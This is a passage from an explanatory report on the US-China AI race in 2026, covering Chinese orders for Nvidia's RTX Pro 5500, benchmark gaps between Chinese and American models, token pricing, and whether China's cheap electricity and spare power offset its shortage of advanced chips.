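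Spending forecasts also suggest that Chinese chips cannot simply replace rented Nvidia ones, since companies could otherwise move their budgets without shrinking them. AsiaOne's sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the US rule, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

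### The RTX Pro 5500

Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia chips that fell within US limits, and in September 2026 Nvidia launched another, the RTX Pro 5500 workstation card. Press reports that month said China's industry ministry intended to approve purchases of the card and that ByteDance was considering buying about a million.

The orders soon went far beyond that. On 20 October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million cards (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). At about $11,400 a card, the orders came to some $35 billion. The companies wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally get, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*.

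Chinese companies had together already ordered more than 6 million chips, while Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, according to 권 (2026) in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. By early December, they had ordered more than 10 million, while planned production was 6 million over one to two years, according to 정 (2026) in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*.

Buyers mainly wanted the card for inference, but in early tests ByteDance and other companies found that they could link large numbers of the cards to pre-train small models. Pre-training, the first and most demanding stage of training, uses more electricity and costs more to run on these cards than on data-centre chips. The linked cards can partly replace rented chips, but they are not suited to training a model the size of Kimi K4.

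The order figures almost certainly overstate how many cards Chinese companies would buy. Nvidia told some customers that it could fill only 5% to 10% of their requests. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for a million. Orders kept climbing after the shortage became public, which is consistent with inflated ordering, though the November rule probably added real demand too.

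#### Had any arrived?

Nvidia planned to send the first samples in December 2026 and start commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. The tests by ByteDance and others suggest that some cards had reached Chinese companies' engineers by the beginning of December, though possibly outside China. No commercial delivery had been reported by 3 December.

The first shipments look small. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives a much lower figure than the 5% to 10% that Reuters reported in October, though the two estimates may cover different periods. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) also gives 1%, for deliveries over four months, and reports that buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027. One per cent of 6 million cards is 60,000, worth about $700 million.

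The main obstacle was manufacturing capacity. Washington allowed the card and Beijing was reportedly willing to let it in, but Kwon expects Nvidia to reserve much of its capacity at TSMC for its Rubin chips. Small deliveries in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of whether Chinese companies wanted the card or their government objected to it.

#### How firm was Beijing's refusal?

The RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which China's internet regulator rejected in September 2025. Within a year of that rejection, another part of the Chinese government was reportedly preparing to approve the 5500. Companies had also changed their minds. Many at first thought the 6000D was too expensive for what it did, but its price in China doubled after Nvidia discontinued it.

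The evidence for the ministry's intention comes from press reports, but a public document supports them. On 13 October a technology company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange disclosed that it would buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s. It warned investors that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery, but it did not list Chinese customs as a risk. A listed company would be unlikely to announce a purchase it expected its own government to forbid.

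Beijing still objected to some Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported in November that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China. The report presumably referred to data-centre products such as the H200, since orders for the workstation card were still growing. The Chinese government was therefore rejecting the more powerful H200 while apparently accepting the weaker workstation card.

A wish to protect Huawei does not fully explain that choice. The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, is much closer in performance to Huawei's Ascend 950PR than the H200 is, so it competes more directly with a chip Huawei was just starting to ship in volume. China more likely let the card in because it was short of computing power for inference. The H200 would have eased the shortage too, but it came with US conditions on testing and use that did not apply to the RTX Pro 5500. It would also have made Chinese labs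 more dependent on Nvidia for training, where a sudden cut-off would hurt them most.

The agencies involved may also have wanted different things, since the internet regulator is responsible for security and the industry ministry has to consider whether companies can get enough chips. This evidence suggests that Beijing's refusal was selective and open to revision, at least for products that eased a shortage and gave Washington no say in how Chinese companies used them. Beijing could withdraw an approval just as easily once Huawei could supply more chips.

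## Why did experts call the US lead in AI precarious, and how large is it?

On 22 May 2026, a week after China reportedly blocked the RTX 5090D V2, the news site Semafor described the US advantage in AI as precarious. In December, American companies still had the best models and far more computing power. But Chinese models cost much less, and developers used them heavily, even in the United States. The size of the US lead therefore depends on what is compared: models, chips, prices or customers.

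### What Semafor reported

The item was only a few sentences long. It treated the ban as a sign that Beijing was determined to make its own advanced chips. It attributed the view that the US lead was precarious to "experts", who pointed to China's cheap energy and manufacturing capacity.

Semafor did not name these experts, who may have been speakers at its April conference in Washington. In a 12 May newsletter, Semafor summarised hundreds of onstage conversations there and found a consensus that the US was ahead in models and chips but that cheaper Chinese models were catching up fast. Semafor did not mention energy or factories in that summary, so the experts could equally have been other people.

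The item ended with an expert's remark to the BBC that a Chinese model may be "only 90% as good" but "10% as expensive". The expert, Selina Xu, studies Chinese technology and made the remark in April, before the ban. She qualified the figures with "maybe", which suggests that she meant them as an illustration.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Some researchers measure the gap in time. They take the best Chinese model, find when an American model first performed as well, and count the months in between. Others compare scores on the same day and report how far the Chinese model falls short, usually as a percentage.

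Both methods require combining many tests into one score. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, has a similar system, described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Both systems estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that hard and easy tests count differently. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if one model solves half the tasks in a set (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91%.

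The percentages below come from Stanford University's AI Index, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), and from Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reports the result for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Date | Chinese model | Gap behind the best US models | Measured by |
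|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best at each point | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best available | 2.7% | Stanford |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best available | 9% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | About 6 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Best available | 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| September 2026 | Best available, after DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence |

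A gap of a few per cent in scores can amount to a lag of many months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or 5.7%. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, American models had needed about seven and a half months to gain 8.7 points. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, they would have needed more than 17 months.

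The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the gap would shrink from 5.7% to 3.4% even though no model had changed.

Easy tests make models look closer than they are, because once every model gets almost everything right, none can be far ahead. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models show the effect:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
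|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in public software | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on browser software | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 is more than 90% as good as GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and only a little over half as good on the last two. The program-rewriting test is also the only one of the five that CAISI keeps private, so developers cannot have trained their models on its questions. Z.AI ranked GLM-5.2's coding above Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

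CAISI belongs to the same department as the agency that writes the export controls, so it has a stake in the findings. But it checked its setup by reproducing Z.AI's own scores on two tests. Estimates from China also vary. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the lag was only two to three months, while Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools.

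### What Kimi K3 changed

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. According to Gordon's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to get so close to the best American models for at least another six months.

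Moonshot published results for its K3 model on 35 tests. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the strongest public model at the time, on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), objected to the choice of tests. Twenty-four of the 35 covered vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. None covered cybersecurity or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics.

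scaling01 then estimated K3's lag on two broader indexes and got very different answers:

- **Artificial Analysis:** 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of this index consists of agentic tasks and short coding problems.
- **Epoch AI's index:** 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 calculated this score from early results, which included advanced mathematics, where K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

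The shorter lag is probably the better guide for a company that wants help with ordinary programming. The longer one is a better measure of general ability, because it is based on more varied tests and the index adjusts for their difficulty.

K3 was much further behind in cyberattacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models did so in six and seven. When tested on 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never built an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. The leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

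Comparisons of public models also leave out models that American labs have not released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, including GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 two months later.

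K3 weakened the assumption that a company had to buy an American model to get near-frontier coding, though it did not erase the US lead. Anyone with enough hardware could download and run K3, and no US company could withdraw it.

### How Chinese labs can catch up with fewer chips

Distillation, or training a new model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer avoid part of the work that made the stronger model expensive. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the new one's answers. The developer pays only for the queries and the extra training, without repeating the failed experiments that the American company paid for.

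In a spring 2026 memo quoted in *The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the White House accused Chinese organisations of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil US models without detection. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, said in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) that he would expect a bigger gap between US and Chinese models without distillation.

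Distillation's exact contribution is hard to measure. scaling01 found that Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American labs' scores since the autumn of 2025, which is what heavy distillation would produce. But the faster rise could also be because catching up is easier than making new advances, or because the labs tuned their models to a popular set of tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a lab copying their models' answers would have fewer examples to learn from.

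Chinese labs also learn from one another. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot publish research papers and model weights, which lets other labs build on their designs, as TechNode explains.

None of this gives a lab more chips. What a lab can achieve depends roughly on:

effective computing power = chips × how efficiently the lab uses them

Suppose an American lab has 10 times as many chips as a Chinese rival and uses them three times as efficiently. Its effective computing power is 30 times as great. If the rival learns all the American lab's methods, that advantage falls to 10 times and the two labs' models become more alike. The American lab can still use its extra chips to run more experiments, train its next model sooner and serve more customers. It can also use any method that Chinese labs publish.

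Distillation is also limited because someone else must first build a stronger model and leave it accessible. OpenAI and Anthropic made copying harder during 2026, which contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

### The model gap in December 2026

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) described the frontier in late November as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models since K3 came out. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure for the gap predates the latest of these models, so it probably understates the gap in December.

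The lag in months has probably also grown since July, because it increases by a month every month until China releases a better model. On Epoch AI's index, K3 matched American models from February and March 2026. If it were still China's best model in early December, China would be nine to ten months behind. DeepSeek and Z.AI had released newer models by then, which may have shortened the lag, but there is no comparable estimate for them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also wrote that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months.

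Delays to the next Chinese models could lengthen the US lead further. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship model has also stalled. If Moonshot were five months behind at each release and released a model every six months, it would be 11 months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, it would be 17 months behind.

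Gul argues that China depends less on any one company than this suggests, because dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If one is late, another can release something better. For example, Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0 in June. Gordon reports that it matched OpenAI and Anthropic models from February and that Meituan claimed to have trained it entirely on Chinese chips. If so, a Chinese company got within about four months of some leading American models without Nvidia chips.

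Having many AI developers protects China if one of them makes a mistake, but it helps less against a chip shortage or a crackdown on distillation, which affects many of them at once. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing both in November.

The US lead in models can fairly be called precarious in the sense that American companies could lose it within about a year if they stopped improving. But Chinese labs never overtook them on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, and K3 did not either.

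### Total computing power

The US lead is widest in computing power, but it is also hardest to measure there because companies seldom disclose how many chips they run. Heim told Time, "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have." Estimates based on chip production put the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips at about 4% of Nvidia's.

That is not the same as China's computing power as a share of America's, since Nvidia sells all over the world, including some chips to China. Without a licence, it could not legally ship China any chip with more than about 0.3 times the processing power of an H100. It shipped 678,000 chips there in the first half of 2026. If it shipped as many in the second half, and all were within that limit, the year's shipments would add at most 0.4 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's 0.88 million. The total would be less than 6% of the roughly 23 million that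 Nvidia produces worldwide. This leaves out smuggled chips and smaller Chinese suppliers, but also the chips that Google makes for itself.

Rented chips make China's computing power harder to measure. An Nvidia chip in Malaysia that trains a Chinese model adds to China's total only if chips are counted by user rather than by location.

Beijing's own choices have helped keep the gap wide. The January 2026 licensing policy could have let China buy up to 890,000 H200s, according to a report cited by Ostrovsky from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Those chips would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

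The chip shortage limits both what Chinese companies can train and what they can earn from a good model. TechNode points out that low prices attract customers, but a company needs enough chips to answer all their requests.

### What is "90% as good" worth at a tenth of the price?

AI companies charge business customers by the token. In July 2026, Gordon reports, a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words, cost:

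| Model | Price | Share of Fable's price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable | $50.00 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | 2% |

Xu's 10% figure is therefore close to the price of GLM-5.2. The bank UBS estimated that Chinese models often cost 10% to 20% as much as foreign ones, according to TechNode. But the discount was smaller on the Chinese model closest to the frontier. Moonshot had charged $2.50 for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), so Moonshot's price rose sixfold in eight months.

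Comparing prices per token can also exaggerate how much a customer saves on a finished job. scaling01 notes that K3 needs more tokens than American models to reach an answer. If it used twice as many as Fable, the customer would save 40% instead of 70%.

UBS attributes the low prices mainly to engineering. Chinese models tend to use a smaller share of their parameters for each task. K3, for example, sends each token through 16 of its 896 expert subnetworks, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Leading Chinese providers also keep their chips busy more than 70% of the time, compared with an industry norm of 40% to 50%. Cheap electricity helps too. UBS estimates gross margins of 20% to 40%, which suggests Chinese companies are not simply selling below cost.

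Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose an American model solves 80% of a company's tasks at $1 per attempt. A Chinese model that is 90% as good solves 72%, at $0.10 per attempt. The cost per solved task is:

- **American model:** $1.00 ÷ 0.80 = $1.25
- **Chinese model:** $0.10 ÷ 0.72 ≈ $0.14

The Chinese model looks about nine times cheaper. But a failure may cost the company something as well, such as an employee's time to redo the work. If each failure costs F dollars, the average cost per task is:

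- **American model:** $1.00 + 0.20F
- **Chinese model:** $0.10 + 0.28F

The two models' total costs are equal when 0.08F = $0.90, or F = $11.25. The Chinese model is cheaper overall when F is lower, and the American model is cheaper when F is higher. For an employee who costs $70 an hour, $11.25 covers less than ten minutes of work. A wrong tag on a photograph costs far less than that to fix, while a fault in a payment system could cost thousands of times more.

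A company that can spot failures cheaply, for example by running automatic tests on code, can also try the Chinese model first and send only the failures to the American one. The average cost is then $0.10 + 0.28 × $1.00 = $0.38 per task. If the American model can solve everything the Chinese one can, the company still solves 80% of its tasks, for little more than a third of the price of using the American model alone.

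### Which models do businesses use?

Many companies split their work this way. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes businesses using cheap models for summaries, customer service and routine code, and expensive ones for their hardest problems. DoorDash, the US delivery company, gives what it calls "lower-level work" to Kimi, Gordon reports. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Cursor built one of its coding models on Kimi.

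Tan and Li's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* found that Chinese industry leaders increasingly aimed to spread "good enough" models widely instead of building the most advanced ones.

The most quoted figures on AI model use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. In one week in July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that US companies used there. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model, with about 85 trillion tokens, according to China Daily.

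OpenRouter is a poor sample of all businesses because it attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also counts tokens, which favours cheap models. If Chinese models handled 57% of tokens at a tenth of the American price, they would receive about 12% of the spending.

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Time that revenue was the best measure of how widely people use AI, because it shows they find a product worth paying for. American companies look stronger on that measure, although the available comparison is a year old. In late 2025, OpenAI alone had revenue of more than $20 billion a year, while Alibaba's whole cloud division, which sells much more than AI models, had about $22 billion.

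## Do cheap energy and manufacturing capacity make up for fewer chips?

By December 2026, cheap energy and manufacturing capacity had not made up for China having fewer chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has far more power available for AI than its chips can use, while some American companies own chips that they don't yet have the power to run. Cheap power saves Chinese companies some money, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. China's factories can make solar panels, data-centre modules and robots in huge numbers, but not the most advanced chips.

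Semafor's unnamed experts cited China's strengths in energy and manufacturing when they called the US lead precarious. Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Fortune (2026) in March that China "basically has unlimited access to cheap energy" while the United States has a "massive energy bottleneck". There is better evidence for the US bottleneck than for the claim that China's energy is cheap.

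### Electricity supply

In 2025 China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity and the United States 4,670 TWh, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The bank also cites a forecast of new generating capacity from the research company BloombergNEF. The demand forecasts in the table come from *Electricity 2026* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the construction times come from Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

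| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,707 TWh | 4,670 TWh |
| Increase in yearly generation since 2019 | Over 2,500 TWh | 221 TWh |
| Forecast increase in yearly demand, 2025 to 2030 | About 2,600 TWh | Over 420 TWh |
| Forecast new generating capacity by 2030 | Over 3,400 GW | About 600 GW |
| Time to build a data centre | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |

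China's electricity demand should grow by about 520 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects US demand to grow in five years. Data centres account for about half of the expected US increase.

Chinese power stations could produce 3,790 gigawatts (GW) at the end of November 2025, 17.1% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's Installed Power Capacity Sees Steady Expansion* (2025). That implies an increase of about 550 GW. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Xinhua reported that the total had passed 4,000 GW by the end of May 2026.

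Data centres can rely on less power than these capacity figures suggest. The Beijing research centre CEEP-BIT reports that China added 398 GW in the first ten months of 2025, and pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025) shows that 323 GW of that was solar and wind. Solar panels produce nothing at night, when data centres still need power. If 3,790 GW of power stations ran continuously, they would generate about 33,200 TWh a year, three times what China actually generated.

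Coal covers much of the shortfall when solar and wind output falls. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report, that most Chinese coal plants run less than half the time, so they could supply data centres during these periods. China is also building 36 nuclear reactors with a total capacity of 38.9 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

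Beijing wants AI to use up some of this surplus. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) notes that the largest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grid operators often have to cut wind and solar output because nobody needs the power. China's new five-year energy plan calls for connecting computing centres directly to clean power. Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* describes how planners in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, start with the available power and then decide how much computing to build.

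### Is Chinese power cheaper?

JPMorganChase puts the average price of a kilowatt-hour in late 2025 at 8 cents in China and 18 cents in the United States. But the US figure is close to the household price. In August 2026, American households paid 18.16 cents, commercial customers 14.47 cents and industrial customers 9.64 cents, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

Energy-intensive industries pay less for electricity in the United States than in China. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* reports that in 2025 such industries in the European Union paid over twice the US price and nearly 50% more than the Chinese price, so the Chinese price was at least a third higher than the US price. Nieboer's *Name the Country (China or US)* puts the difference between the US and Chinese prices in an earlier IEA chart at 2.5 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

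Local electricity prices matter more to a data centre than the national average. According to JPMorganChase, data centres pay 7 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, 6 to 8 cents around Dallas, and 15 to 22 cents in Silicon Valley. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has become China's largest AI computing hub, the price is 0.30 to 0.35 yuan, or about 4.8 cents at the middle of the range.

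Some accounts overstate how much that price saves. Caixin Global reports that a 1 GW data centre in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan a year, or $741.5 million according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. Such a centre uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the saving would be 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and electricity elsewhere would have to cost about 13 cents. Electricity in Beijing or Shanghai typically costs 8 cents, which would put the saving closer to $280 million.

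### What cheap power saves

Nvidia's B300 draws 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 2.5 to include its share of the servers, networking and cooling, which brings the B300 to 3.5 kilowatts, or 30,660 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs continuously. A year of that electricity costs $2,956 at the US industrial price and $1,472 at Ulanqab's price, a saving of $1,484.

Over four years the saving comes to about $5,900, or 15% of the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs. That would be useful, but Chinese companies cannot legally buy the B300 for use in China. Goujon and colleagues calculate that Huawei's CloudMatrix system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system to do the same computing. If the same ratio applies to the B300, the bills for equal work are:

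| Hardware and electricity price | Energy a year | Price per kWh | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dallas | 30,660 kWh | 7.0 cents | $2,146 |
| Nvidia, US industrial average | 30,660 kWh | 9.6 cents | $2,956 |
| Nvidia, US commercial average | 30,660 kWh | 14.5 cents | $4,437 |
| Huawei, Ulanqab | 76,650 kWh | 4.8 cents | $3,679 |

The break-even US price is 4.8 × 2.5 = 12 cents. An American data centre that pays less than 12 cents spends less on electricity than one in Ulanqab using Huawei chips, even though Ulanqab has some of the cheapest power in China.

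Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered energy subsidies of up to 50% for domestic chips after technology companies complained to regulators about their costs. The subsidies lowered the price of electricity to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to the Financial Times, cited by Wccftech. A chip that is half as efficient uses twice the energy for the same work, so halving the electricity price only brings the bill back to what it would have been with the H20 at full price.

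Even free electricity would not make up for a serious shortage of chips, because electricity costs little compared with building and equipping a data centre. JPMorganChase notes that electricity can make up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs, but those exclude the purchase of chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one data centre in Ulanqab cost $8.4 billion to build and equip, and that its computing equipment draws 221 megawatts. At 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity costs about $93 million a year, or 1.1% of the initial investment.

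### Chips waiting for electricity

Cheap power lowers the cost of running a chip, while available power determines whether the chip runs at all. The computing power that a country can use is the smaller of two amounts:

1. chips × computing power per chip
2. electricity available ÷ electricity needed per unit of computing

If a country can power fewer chips than it can buy, buying more adds no computing capacity until more power arrives. This is a much stronger argument for China's energy advantage than the comparison of electricity prices. At the November rental price of $7.19 an hour, a B300 left without power for a month loses about $5,200 in potential rental income, more than Ulanqab's cheap power would save in three years.

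Some American data centres have reached this limit. Amazon stored Nvidia racks in warehouses because certain US sites lacked the power to run them, according to internal emails obtained by Business Insider and reported in TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks, which contain B300 chips, in August 2026 and about another $3 billion of them each month after that. At $40,000 a chip, $5 billion would buy at most 125,000 B300s, which would have nearly a third of the combined computing power of all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. But the $5 billion covers all of Amazon's deliveries that month, and only some of those racks went into storage.

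An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". Companies have reasons to buy early when chips are scarce, and buildings, cooling equipment and power are seldom ready at the same time. But Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre. According to 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, it also has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks sites that could lose their promised power. In 2023 Amazon's infrastructure chief promised that its capacity shortage would end before 2027, but the company now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 as well.

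Rental prices are weaker evidence. The hourly price of renting a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, rose from $4.29 in January to $6.01 in October. That shows a shortage of working chips, but the price would rise whether power or chips were scarce.

The United States has enough electricity overall, but TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) describes a local problem, in which companies can build data centres faster than utilities can build the power plants, transmission lines and connections to serve them. The construction times in the table therefore leave out the wait for power, which may be the longest wait for US data centres. Local opposition adds to the delays, and Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) reports that some places have stopped approving data centres altogether. In a Gallup poll cited by JPMorganChase,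 seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area.

The queue for grid connections makes the shortage look worse than it is. According to McKinsey's *Powering AI*, developers often file several requests for one project to see which site gets power first, and some want a connection only to sell the site. Companies that sell power equipment also have a reason to stress the shortage. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (2026) is based on a report that found electricity to be the main limit on data centres. That report came from Bloom Energy, which makes on-site generators.

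### How American companies are getting power

Many data centre developers are generating their own electricity, which lets a data centre open before the local utility is ready to connect it. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes AI labs installing gas turbines, engines and fuel cells beside their data centres. Rabobank's *Data centers are building a parallel energy system in the US* presents this as a national trend.

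On-site power can be worth having even at a high price. If it cost twice the US industrial average, the extra cost would be $2,956 a year for each B300, and renting the chip out 17 days sooner could bring in that much. But developers still have to get the equipment, and Goujon and colleagues point to order backlogs for gas turbines and for transformers, which convert electricity to the voltage a site needs.

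Labour is scarce too. Amazon is paying for housing in West Texas so that plumbers and electricians can live near a project for the two or three years it will take to finish. It is also spending $1 billion to win over towns that oppose its data centres, TechSpot reports.

These difficulties have slowed construction but not stopped it. Amazon already operates 13.9 GW of data-centre capacity and is developing another 44 GW across 16 states. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Goujon and colleagues expect US power supplies to stay tight until 2030, and advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal plants and long-duration storage to offer more relief after that.

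### Why China's spare power has not closed the gap

By 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 GW of data centres, more than twice as much as the United States, according to Goujon and colleagues. Goldman Sachs, cited by Fortune, expects China to have 400 GW of spare capacity by then.

China's chips would use very little of the 280 GW. The Ulanqab data centre that Epoch AI studied has the computing power of about 123,000 Nvidia H100s and draws 221 megawatts. At that rate, Huawei's entire expected output for 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, would need 1.6 GW before cooling, or less than 1% of the total.

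Actual electricity use supports the same conclusion. Ulanqab's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 0.9 GW. Amazon's operating capacity is about 15 times as large, although its data centres do much besides AI and do not always run at full power.

The largest US cloud companies also outspend their four biggest Chinese counterparts on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Ma cites. Ma suggests that Chinese companies spend less partly because they can use state-backed data centres. A shortage of chips to buy would also reduce their spending.

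The American power shortage would have to become much worse to cancel out the US lead in chips. If half of Nvidia's 2026 output sat unplugged for a year, the other half would still have about 13 times the computing power of everything Huawei was expected to make. Idle chips are expensive for Amazon and slow the growth of American computing, but they do not bring China close to parity.

Spare electricity would matter more if China could make many more chips, because its data centres could then run inefficient chips in large numbers. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China's 280 GW could support as much computing as 110 GW of Nvidia systems, after allowing for Huawei's higher energy use. They think this would be enough to match American computing in 2030 if Chinese factories could supply the chips. Trivium China (2025) likewise describes China as having abundant power but too few advanced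 chips, and the United States as having the reverse.

### What China's factories can do

Goujon and colleagues score countries from 0 to 4 on each part of the AI supply chain, based mainly on market share. The partners in this table are the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and a few others.

| Part of the supply chain | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
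| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
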